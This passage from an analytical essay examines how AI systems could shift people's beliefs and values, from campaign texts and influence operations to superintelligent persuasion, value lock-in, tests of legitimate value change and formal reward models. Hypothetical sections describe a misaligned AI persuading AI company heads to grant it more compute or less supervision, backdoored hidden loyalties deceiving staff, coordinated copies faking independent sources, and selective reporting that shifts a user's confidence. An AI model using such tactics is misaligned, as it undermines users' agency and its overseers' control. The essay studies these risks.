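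Text messages were closer to the experiments, because voters could reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day, some of them designed to change minds. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that an AI assistant sent texts supporting the candidate Chris Taylor to more than 1.1 million people in Wisconsin, and that just over 10,000 of them, about 0.9%, replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 10 points and no one else had moved, the average shift across all recipients would have been about 0.09 points.

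Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% of voters replied and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three voters in every thousand. Some people in the industry doubt that better writing will help much. In *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), they told NPR that political texts are limited and annoying whether or not AI writes them.

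### Influence operations

Foreign propagandists also struggle to find an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used ChatGPT. None of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

More recent operations have spread further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian campaign that invented journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian campaign at 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, and the Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles under false names. Tadepalli's description of such operations as hilariously ineffective is therefore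 out of date.

But the Russians owed much of their success to people. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that they recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and whose own work made up much of what the centre published. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. An elaborate operation can also fail to find readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that had a fake think tank and an index ranking countries by "sovereignty", but appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

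The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not how many people it persuades. A newspaper can print a false story without changing any reader's mind, and a small audience of officials could matter more than a large one. The influence of operators who join an existing argument is also hard to isolate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, a topic Americans were already debating.

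### Defaults, norms and the long run

A company that runs a popular assistant can change what it tells all its users at once, without having to compete for their attention as campaigns and propagandists do. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer what millions of users believe. In this case the claims were easy to notice because they had nothing to do with what users had asked. The episode shows that a single change can reach many users, but not whether the claims persuaded anyone.

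The stealth trial tested a subtler version and found an effect of about one percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. Even an effect that small can matter when it pushes everyone the same way, and one point is enough to decide a close election. The trial's assistant also had to wait for a suitable point in the conversation, while an assistant's default outlook can affect which example it picks or which source it cites in any conversation.

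Control by a few companies could also weaken the rival influences that would otherwise cancel a slant. Suppose two assistants each serve half the population. If one moves its users 2 points towards a policy and the other moves its users 2 points away, the average stays the same, but if both move their users in the same direction, the average shifts by 2 points. Evidence that AI suggestions make people's writing more alike gives some reason to expect assistants to lean the same way, but companies also have commercial reasons to make theirs different, and users can switch.

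The experiments also cover only part of what persuasion can involve. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI probably doesn't yet outperform professionals outside the lab. Linch defines persuasion to include building relationships, shaping preferences and changing what everyone takes to be common knowledge, and a ten-minute conversation about a policy tests hardly any of these. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) adds that persuasive AI could entrench preferences people would not have reached through better reflection.

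Norms could spread an effect beyond the people who receive the message directly. If Anna's friends all have assistants that treat moving away for work as normal, her friends may come to talk that way, and she may absorb the norm without discussing it with any AI. The formula would then underestimate the change, because it counts only people who received the message directly. But norms can also hold change back, since someone whose assistant has persuaded her in private may keep quiet if she thinks her neighbours disagree.

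### Why elections are a poor test of slow change

Tadepalli looked for a late swing that the polls had missed. A slow change in values would not create a gap between the polls and the election result, because pollsters would be interviewing people whose values had already changed. The change might not alter the result either. If supporters of both parties came to care more about their careers and less about their parents' wishes, each party could keep the same share of the vote. Parties also adjust their policies to suit voters, and voters respond to prices, scandals and candidates as well as to their own values.

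Change that comes from younger generations replacing older ones is also small from one election to the next. Suppose AI lessons shift a value by 0.2 standard deviations in everyone who grows up with them, about the largest shift that the Chinese politics course produced in students' attitudes. Suppose the shift lasts for life, older adults don't change, and young people who had the lessons replace one adult in 60 each year. The average among adults then moves by 0.2 ÷ 60, or about 0.0033 standard deviations a year.

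Over the two years between American national elections, that comes to about 0.007. Even if the country were evenly divided and people voted on this value alone, only about 0.3% of voters would switch sides, changing the gap between the parties by roughly half a point. Morris reports that polls typically miss by 2.8 points. After 30 years, though, half of adults would have grown up with the lessons, and about 4% of voters would have switched, changing the gap by 8 points.

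These inputs are invented, and over 30 years families, schools and rival AI systems could counteract the effect. But an election held less than four years after ChatGPT's release would look much the same whether AI was changing people's values slowly or not at all. Researchers also lack the kind of comparison that the Brazilian soap opera study used, because ChatGPT became available across most of the world at almost the same time.

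## What a superintelligent system could add

Nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including social skill. Researchers can extend the trends measured in existing models and reason about abilities that those models had no chance to use. The trends suggest modest gains in a single conversation. The arguments for much larger effects concern what a system could do over years, with access to much more of a person's life, and little direct evidence supports them.

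### Extending the measured trend

In the 2025 experiments on British policies, one conversation moved opinions 1.59 points further with each tenfold increase in training computation. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 4.8 points (three tenfold steps of 1.59 points each). The table extends Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates for different groups of models in the same way.

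| Models behind the trend | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | Gain from a thousandfold increase (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 4.8 | 3.2 to 6.4 |
| Open models trained in the same way | 1.83 | 5.5 | 4.3 to 6.8 |
| Companies' own models | 0.32 | 1.0 | −3.5 to 5.6 |

The most persuasive model in those experiments moved people by about 12 points, so the first row implies a total of about 17. Results from 2026 show no sign of a sudden leap. A range of models up to GPT-5.4 averaged about 13 points, less than the 2025 estimate of 15.9 for the best combination of model, strategy and training. The policies and instructions differed, so this comparison is only rough.

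The straight line may overstate how persuasive future models will be, because the scale stops at 100 and people who already agree have little room to move. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial support and 3.7 points among those with fairly high support. The limit of the scale may explain part of that difference.

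Reading speed also limits how much an AI can say in a conversation. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which take about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Conversations lasted roughly 14 minutes, so a model couldn't double the text without making them longer. If persuasion rises by the same amount with each doubling of claims, as the gap between the slowed and full-speed AI suggests, another doubling would add about 2.6 points. A system would need better arguments to go much further.

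The line could also be too low. The conversations were in text and between strangers, while a future system could use a voice, a face and an existing relationship. The models argued for one position in one sitting, so the line leaves out anything a system might gain by planning ahead. Post-training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Two more improvements like that would add 7 points, compared with 4.8 from a thousandfold increase in computation, though nobody knows whether such improvements keep adding up.

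### Abilities the experiments did not test

On one proposal, a superintelligence could build an accurate model of Anna's mind, try thousands of arguments on it, and use only the best one on her. This idea comes up in the discussion of *slightly super persuasion will do*, an online essay about AI and political power. The earlier formula for personalisation, r × s × E(k), gives the gain, where r is how well the system predicts Anna's reactions, s is how much arguments differ in their particular effect on her, and E(k) grows slowly with the number of arguments tried. For a million independent arguments, E(k) is about 4.9. If s is 2 points, perfect prediction (r = 1) would gain 9.7 points, but an r of 0.14, one of the values that fits the 2025 results, would gain only 1.4.

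A better r requires evidence about what would have happened if someone had said something different to Anna. Ordinary text contains little such evidence. The system could experiment on real people, which is slow, or on simulated people, who may not react as real people would. If it searched a million arguments using a faulty simulation, it would tend to pick arguments that work only because of the faults.

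A system that could plan over years might not need arguments to change someone's values. To get Anna to put her career first, it could recommend a demanding course this year, an internship in another city next year and a flat near the office the year after. Each suggestion would be sensible on its own. But the system would need to keep the same aim throughout, its memory would have to survive every update, and Anna could never switch to a rival. It would also need to know which long plans work, and testing a five-year plan takes five years. If a plan depends on ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success, it works about 11% of the time, although a system that revised the plan as it went would do better.

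Years of contact would also allow an AI to earn trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, describes a hypothetical politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spends $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later says that a long-serving adviser is disloyal, the politician believes it. The problem is hard because this trust is reasonable. If an honest assistant and one waiting to tell a single lie would both have given the same 200 correct answers, the user cannot tell from those answers which one they have.

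A persuader that coordinates millions of conversations could learn faster. Suppose a system tries each of two versions of an argument on half a million people and measures their opinions on a 100-point scale. If those opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the system could estimate the difference between the two versions' effects to within about 0.1 points, far more precisely than any experiment described so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, a speculative essay from 2020, argues that earlier propagandists had slower and noisier feedback, so they could never refine strategies that work only in exactly the right form.

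Coordination could also make one source look like many. The imagined politician might hear doubts about the adviser from the chief of staff, a think-tank report and angry emails from voters, all influenced by the same AI. Treating these as independent would be the same mistake as treating a flatterer's repeated agreement as new evidence. To coordinate this way, copies of the AI would need shared records, or at least the same leanings. They would also risk exposure, because a pattern that runs through a million conversations leaves a great deal of evidence, and two people who compare notes may find it.

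If a superintelligent system controlled the channels people use to check claims, they would be less likely to discover that it was misleading them. Suppose Anna thinks a policy has a 50% chance of working, and there are ten accurate reports on it, five favourable and five unfavourable. Each favourable report should multiply her odds by 1.5, and each unfavourable one should divide them by 1.5. If she reads all ten, they cancel out and she stays at 50%. If her assistant passes on all five favourable reports but only two unfavourable ones, her odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and her confidence rises to 77%, even though every report she read was accurate. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes selective or biased reporting as a much bigger problem than fake news.

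This works only if Anna gets most of her information through the assistant and thinks its selection is fair. A friend, a newspaper or a second assistant could supply the missing reports, and if the policy affects her heating bill, she will see the change herself. Values are harder to check against experience, since nothing as clear as a bill would show her that she has given too much weight to her career.

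Finally, a system could change a person's circumstances or friends. An assistant that screens job adverts, books travel and suggests people to meet could surround Anna with ambitious colleagues in a distant city. Of the proposed abilities, this one has the best evidence that it can affect values, because emigration has changed them. But the results are hard to steer, and even the fall of communist rule had no clear effect on people's values in the first few years. The system would also need many other people to cooperate, unknowingly or for pay. Some writers also count bribery and blackmail as persuasion, but these change what people do rather than what they think is right.

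### Arguments over a ceiling

The main argument for a ceiling on AI persuasion is that people are good at resisting influence. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues propose that humans have mental mechanisms for judging what others tell them. Without these mechanisms, communication might not remain worthwhile, because it exposes listeners to error and deceit. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the paper, later extended the argument to mass persuasion. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that preachers, politicians and advertisers almost never change public opinion much, and that people are too hard to influence rather than too easy. *Bonus*, a compilation episode of the organisation's podcast, includes his argument that even a superhuman AI would not be very persuasive.

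*Book Review*, a critical essay on Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday*, quotes him as saying that persuading people takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". An assistant that had helped Anna well for ten years could offer the trust and expertise, and at least appear to offer sound arguments, so it might persuade her even on Mercier's account. The review also argues that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation can work. Vigilance seems to fail against some of what AI already does, since people in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

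But an AI that depends on trust has to be right most of the time, and it risks that trust whenever it makes a claim people can check. The essay about the politician is consistent with this limit. It predicts that AI could persuade most people to do something slightly outside what their society considers normal, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. A long series of such steps could still take people far from what their society originally considered normal, if each step came to seem normal before the next.

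There may also be less room to improve on humans in persuasion than in mathematics, because humans evolved under pressure to persuade one another but not to prove theorems. This argument also appears in the discussion of *slightly super persuasion will do*. AI models have already outperformed champion debaters, but they only matched them when researchers limited the models to human speed and length. This is consistent with the models' arguments being not much better than the best human ones, though it doesn't show that better ones are impossible.

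Even a very capable persuader is limited by how much attention it can get. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how strongly they affect those people, so reach can matter more than skill. A popular assistant already has its users' attention, but the trial of stealth persuasion found little effect. A system that planned ahead, chose its moments well and also influenced what people read might do better than one that dropped occasional hints.

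People might learn to distrust known persuaders. *slightly super persuasion will do* reports a friend's argument that societies, unlike software, notice new methods of manipulation and resist them. The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enormous power despite resistance, and suggests that an AI could support many ambitious people and then concentrate on those who did well. These examples are selective, because most people with such ambitions fail, and those who succeed usually need a crisis they didn't create.

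Distrust also has disadvantages. If the AI gives excellent advice on most matters, a politician who double-checks everything will act more slowly than a rival who doesn't. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive so far. Distrust is therefore most likely to protect people where relying on AI brings them little advantage.

Rival AIs could expose one another's falsehoods, but only if a rival can see the false claim, has a reason to challenge it, and can reach the person who heard it. A rival may never see a private conversation, and AIs with different goals might still cooperate. If two trusted AIs argued in front of the politician, the politician might find the lie or might just side with the AI they prefer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, equally powerful tools might leave the balance between ideologies unchanged,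 but access will probably be unequal, with larger groups using their money and data to build better tools.

The evidence for a limit on persuasion is strongest for strangers who get one conversation and for campaigns broadcast to people who pay little attention. No advertiser or preacher in Mercier's examples could advise each listener every day and choose most of what they read. If a superintelligent system had much larger effects, they would probably come more from that daily advice and control over reading than from eloquence. How much of this role the system gets depends on how people, companies and governments choose to use it.

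### Who sets the aim

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might have little interest in what most people value. If it wants more computing power or less supervision, it needs particular people to make certain decisions. *slightly super persuasion will do* expects the heads of AI companies to be the first targets, since they control the models and already hope that AI will turn out well. Persuading one of them that a system is safe would require changing that person's beliefs but not their values.

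Some AIs might want to spread their values. Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, argues that an AI with unusual values doesn't have to hide them until it can seize power. It could spread them by writing, making videos, or taking them for granted in conversations with billions of people. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over the world, but could instead reliably shift 1% of what people pursue towards its own preferences. If it cares only about its expected share of the future, shifting what people pursue is worth ten times as much as attempting a takeover.

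Grace concludes that there may be less scheming than people fear, because AIs that promote their values openly are easier to notice than AIs that hide and wait. Grace also concludes that attempts to change human values could come earlier than attempts at takeover, because they need less ability. The comparison assumes that a 1% shift would last, but most measured shifts faded within months. Grace is also thinking mainly of surface preferences, such as fashions and ways of living. One reply to the post adds that much depends on what the AI wants. A liking for red stripes could coexist with everything else people care about, unless the AI wanted everyone to spend all their time making them.

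A company or state has a different advantage, because it can choose how a model behaves before anyone talks to it. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that even if both sides of a dispute have equal access to the best AI, its supplier can decide which positions it will argue for. *Sophistry on steroids* (2025) warns that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. The supplier could do this without lying, and perhaps without meaning to, if it removed whatever its lawyers found risky. An outsider might also tamper with a model's training to give it a hidden loyalty, and the model would then deceive the company's own staff too.

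Users can also set the aim themselves. A religious user might ask for help in keeping her faith, and a party activist might want every opposing argument answered before it can raise a doubt. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, groups will probably use persuasion tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, which would leave fewer and more tightly unified ideologies. Anna might ask her assistant to stop her from becoming someone who neglects her parents. The assistant would serve her present values, but it might also keep her from discovering something that would have changed them. An AI that did exactly what each user asked could therefore make a whole society's values more rigid, even if nobody was trying to manipulate anyone.

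### How a change could become permanent

Values have always changed, partly because the people who hold them die. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values becomes very hard to change for a long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a global version, in which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was previously possible and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

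Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarises how rulers might achieve this with AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of the police and army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution.
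3. It stores copies in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If these steps cut the chance to 0.01%, the average becomes 10,000 years. This doesn't require the regime to persuade anyone, but persuasion could affect whose values go into the constitution. A shift of a few points in opinion normally fades or meets a counterargument. But if it decided who held power when the constitution was written, its effects could outlast the shift itself.

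Forethought describes other routes that act on people directly. If leaders could live for centuries or run as software, the same people could stay in power. If people could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of their own children, each generation could copy its values into the next. The panel studies found the most change among young adults, so a society that fixed its children's values in advance would lose much of the change that ordinarily occurs. A dictator there would need little surveillance, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief, perhaps under social pressure to prove their loyalty.

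A short period of entrenched control can turn into a longer one. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, rulers who were secure for ten years could spend them developing the means to stay in power for fifty.

Most of this depends on technology that doesn't exist. The rulers would have to give an AGI exactly the goals they intended, keep those goals stable, and hold off both rebels and foreign rivals. Forethought isn't confident that such events will happen. It does estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, that the variance in how good the long-term future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought answers the objection that history has never settled down by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it drops into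 a slot.

### Could better advice improve people's values?

The same abilities could help people reason better about what matters. An assistant that knew Anna well could point out that she excuses in herself what she condemns in her cousin, explain how a choice would affect people she has never met, and give her the best case against her own view. People have sometimes adjusted their values after seeing that their conduct didn't match them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, skilled advocacy could also help small charities and campaigns that can't afford professionals. They add that the benefit depends on what AI replaces, since much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading.

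The hope requires good arguments to have some advantage over bad ones when both sides have equally capable help, but a small advantage could be enough. Suppose that some moral views are better than others, and that each of 101 people has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two after hearing both sides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will choose the better view about 84% of the time. If they all rely on the same AI and repeat its mistakes, the figure falls to 55%. A population could therefore reason better than any one of its members, but only if they use many different advisers.

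Good arguments may not have even that small advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay considers it possible but unlikely that true ideas will win out, because two decades of the internet don't seem to have had that effect. It suggests that rules for debate might make this happen in some areas. Moral questions are especially difficult, because a company can easily measure whether an argument convinced someone but has no agreed way to measure whether the argument was right. Unless developers find one, training will tend to improve a system's power to convince faster than its moral judgement.

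## Which changes of value are legitimate

An assistant that helped Anna reason better about what matters would probably change some of her values. A ban on all such influence would therefore prevent good changes as well as harmful ones. A society that had kept its values fixed since 1750 might still accept slavery. The ban would also be hard to define, because keeping someone's values fixed is a form of influence too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an AI closely fitted to a user's past preferences will suit that user less and less as the user and their society change.

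Accepting every change is no better, because an assistant could satisfy Anna either by giving her what she wants or by changing her to want whatever is easiest to supply. Kanwal and Tran point out that measuring how well an AI satisfies people's stated preferences can't show whether it respects their agency or has succeeded in shaping what they want.

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. Designers therefore have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and blocking legitimate ones, which Ammann calls the Value Change Problem. In one of Ammann's examples, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz, listens to it for weeks and comes to love it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because a cult has used drugs and psychological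 pressure on her. Both end up with the same value, so the difference must lie in how they came to hold it. Ammann's provisional answer is that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it.

An AI can block a legitimate change of values without opposing it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value collapse" when people express their values as simple measures, such as grades or step counts, and stop noticing what the measures leave out. If Anna's assistant stores "career comes first" and selects everything she sees to match, she will encounter fewer people and ideas that might change her mind.

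Some critics reject Ammann's starting point. They hold that a person's deepest values are the ones she would never want to change, and that an apparently new value is only a new way of serving an old one. Anna may always have wanted a meaningful life and simply changed her mind about where to find it. But a deepest value that vague would leave open nearly everything an assistant could influence, including whether she lives for her work or her family.

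### Six tests on one conversion

Suppose that Anna puts her career first at 24, but by 27 she is deeply religious and has left her firm for a badly paid job at a charity. Conversations with her AI assistant played a large part in this. People disagree about whether a devout life is better than an ambitious one, so a test of whether such a change is legitimate shouldn't have to settle that. It should work equally well if the assistant had turned a devout Anna into an ambitious one.

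**Prior consent.** Requiring consent would rule out an assistant that set out to convert Anna without asking. A line in the terms of service about "influencing your views" would be too vague to count. Asking her specifically wouldn't work much better, because at 24 she would probably have refused, as would many people who later changed their minds about something important and were glad they did.

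In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a deeper difficulty. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. Beforehand, she doesn't know what her new life would be like, and her present preferences may not be the right ones to judge it by. Paul suggests that she can still choose according to whether she wants to discover who she would become. Anna might well say yes to that, but because she wouldn't be agreeing to any particular result, her consent would cover almost anything the assistant did.

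Another philosopher, Agnes Callard, argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can rationally work towards values they don't yet hold. A student might take a class in classical music because she suspects it is worth loving, even though it still bores her. That suspicion is a provisional reason for going, which she hopes to replace with a fuller one. Since she does the listening and corrects her own responses, the new value is partly her achievement. If Anna envied a religious colleague's calm and asked her assistant to help her understand it, the assistant was more like a music teacher than like someone trying to recruit her to a religion.

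Callard explains how a change of value can be rational even though the person couldn't fully see its point beforehand. But an assistant that knew Anna well could prompt the first suspicion itself, by remarking on how calm her colleague always seems. Aspiration is also too strict a general requirement, because someone who takes in a sick relative out of duty may come to value caring for people without ever having tried to.

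**Later endorsement.** Anna at 27 is grateful for the change, and she has experienced life both before and after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses a test of this kind from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. But the influence may have produced that judgement, as it can in cult members, who are often grateful for how the cult changed them.

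Anyone who can change a person's values could plausibly change her opinion of the change as well. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of people whose values change through honest reflection later approve of the change, compared with 95% of those changed by a skilled manipulator. Anna's gratitude would then be slightly more likely if the assistant had manipulated her than if she had changed her values through honest reflection.

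The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes this objection and proposes that a nudge is legitimate only if people approve of it both before and after. This test is safer, but under it the loss of many prejudices would be illegitimate, since people seldom agree in advance to give them up. It also assumes that the earlier person's judgement is independent. But Anna at 24 had already spent five years with the same assistant, which may have helped make her ambitious.

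A tougher version would have Anna spend six months without the assistant, read a record of how it had steered her, and then say whether she still approved. This would expose changes that depend on constant reinforcement or on her not knowing how they happened. It could still miss the deepest changes, because if Anna had become devout, she might read the record and approve of the steering as God's work.

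One test of legitimacy is whether an assistant changed someone's values by giving truthful reasons. A ban on lying would rule out an assistant that invented miracles to draw a user to religion, but not one that told her only true stories of people who had found peace in religion and none about people who had left it. If the test allows only reasons, it excludes some legitimate changes, because people also come to faith through music, ritual and friendship, which are not arguments but needn't be tricks.

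The philosopher Robert Noggle's influential account of manipulation handles such cases better. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, so that beliefs should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should fit the danger. A manipulator tries to move someone's belief, desire or emotion away from what the manipulator considers ideal for that person. On this view, an assistant may talk to Anna about death after her father falls ill, because grief and fear fit the situation, but it should not bring up death on a lonely evening to make her more frightened than she has reason to be.

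This account is hard to apply to an AI because it depends on the influencer's own view of what Anna should feel, and it's unclear whether an assistant has one. Using an outside standard instead would mean taking a side on religion, because believers and atheists disagree about whether awe and a sense of sin are fitting responses to the world.

**Awareness of the influence.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that undermines a person's control over their own decisions. Stealth persuasion would clearly fit this definition. But awareness may not protect Anna, since warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't stop it from shifting people's attitudes. Awareness also can't be required for every change, because people absorb values from parents, colleagues and a new country without noticing. Bardi and Goodwin propose in *The dual route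 to value change* that values can change automatically as well as through effort. It seems more reasonable to require that the assistant tell Anna what it is doing if she asks, and that its influence would last even if she found out about it.

**Ability to leave.** Anna can cancel her subscription at any time, but she would lose eight years of stored conversations and an assistant that runs her diary. Some companion chatbots also put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. Being able to leave protects her most in the early months, when she can still judge what is happening by her old values. Once the change is complete, even an easy exit doesn't protect her, because she no longer wants to leave. But a change can be legitimate even if it is hard to undo, as with becoming a parent or taking marriage vows, which people do partly to bind themselves.

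**Whether the influencer gains.** If a church paid the company for each new member, Anna would have good reason to distrust the advice she got. But teachers and therapists also earn money by changing people, and a sincere missionary may gain nothing. An AI can also do harm that benefits nobody, as when training on approval produces flattery that nobody wanted. So a payment is a reason to look more closely at how the influence worked, but it doesn't settle whether the change was legitimate.

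Each test fails in some cases, so it makes more sense to treat them all as evidence about the process than to look for one that settles the question. If Anna raised the subject, heard from people who had lost their faith as well as people who had found it, could easily have stopped in the first few months, and still approves of the change after time away, there is little to object to. If the assistant kept returning to religion when she was lonely because a church was paying for it, the change was illegitimate even if she is happier. Whether a change is legitimate is separate from whether it leaves her better off, and a fair process can still lead someone to a bad value.

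### Scores that the AI can change

Carroll and colleagues express the problem in mathematics. In the usual model of a decision-making AI, the system takes an action a in a situation s, which leads to a new situation s′, and it earns a score R(s, a, s′). The scoring function R never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with one that depends on the person's present state of mind, θ:

score = R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′)

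In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), the AI's actions can change both the situation and θ, which determines how the person will score everything the AI does later. In this model, θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so a change in θ need not be a change in values.

An AI in this model should choose the plan with the highest total score, but there is no single total until someone decides whose scores count. If θ<sub>0</sub> is the person at the start, θ<sub>H</sub> the person at the end and θ<sub>t</sub> the person at step t, three natural choices are:

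- earlier self: add up R<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub> over all steps
- later self: add up R<sub>θ<sub>H</sub></sub> over all steps
- self at each moment: add up R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>, with each step scored by the person as she is then

Suppose Anna's assistant makes one choice a year for two years. It can encourage religion or stay quiet about it. A year of encouragement leaves her devout at the end of it, and a quiet year leaves her putting work first, whatever she was like before. The two versions of Anna score each kind of year like this:

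| | Quiet year | Year of encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Anna when she puts work first | 3 | 1 |
| Anna when she is devout | 9 | 5 |

Devout Anna is happier with life in general, but she would rather pray than hear a machine recommend it. Anna starts out putting work first. If the assistant stays quiet in the first year and encourages religion in the second, she puts work first throughout both years and is devout at the end. Her earlier self scores this plan 3 + 1 = 4, and her later self scores it 9 + 5 = 14. The other plans work out as follows:

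| Plan for the two years | Earlier self | Later self | Self at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, then quiet | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quiet, then encourage | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Encourage, then quiet | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Encourage, then encourage | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Each rule leads to a different plan. By the earlier self's scores, two quiet years are best. By the later self's scores, the assistant should convert Anna at the last moment, because the converted Anna will look back and score everything more generously. If she scores each moment as it happens, the assistant should convert her at once and then leave her in peace to enjoy it.

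But neither version of Anna wants the encouragement. Devout Anna would give two quiet years 18 points, more than any other plan. Encouragement comes out best under two of the rules only because they let the assistant choose who scores the plans.

The result also depends on counting a point from one Anna the same as a point from the other. If devout Anna's scores were a third as large, all three rules would recommend two quiet years. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between selves make sense.

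### When the two selves disagree

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can reverse the preferences of a man called Bob by showing him conspiracy theories. At first Bob scores seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, leaving him alone for three steps earns 30 points and converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximises the total converts him.

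They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If an AI adds up scores moment by moment, and the changed person's average score would be higher than any it could get from the unchanged person, changing her will eventually give the AI a higher total.

A second example uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has more energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, yet any formula based only on the scores gives the same result for both. The difference must depend on something the scores don't measure, such as whether the AI told the truth or whether people have good reason to trust the later self. The formal approach therefore can't replace tests of how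 a change came about.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose scores an AI should serve. Each rule either can lead the AI to influence people in ways they may not want or is so cautious that the AI can do very little.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
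| Final | The self at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The self at the start | Can lock values in, or push someone into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had without the AI | Can't help her improve on that path, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each moment, if her path stays the same as without the AI | Often permits almost nothing |
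| Myopic | The present self, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One self that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the AI may still lead her away from it |
| Unambiguous benefit (ParetoUD) | Every self she could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

The fault in the initial objective is the least obvious. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet who hates being one. The AI keeps encouraging him because the initial objective counts only the values he had at the start.

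Limiting a system to planning one step ahead prevents slow manipulation but not clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. A system that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. But planning further ahead also gives the system time to change what people want.

The last objective comes closest to Pettigrew's test. It allows a plan only if every self the person could become would find it at least as good as having no AI. This protects Bob but leaves Diana on the sofa. In four of the five worked examples, it recommends only the plan in which the AI does nothing or carries on as normal.

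Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble some of the faulty objectives. Recommender systems that add up clicks over time are close to the real-time objective. Ordinary training on human feedback resembles the final objective because people judge a reply after reading it, so a reply that wins them over by flattery scores well. The resemblance is loose and depends on simplifying assumptions about what people reveal and how they change.

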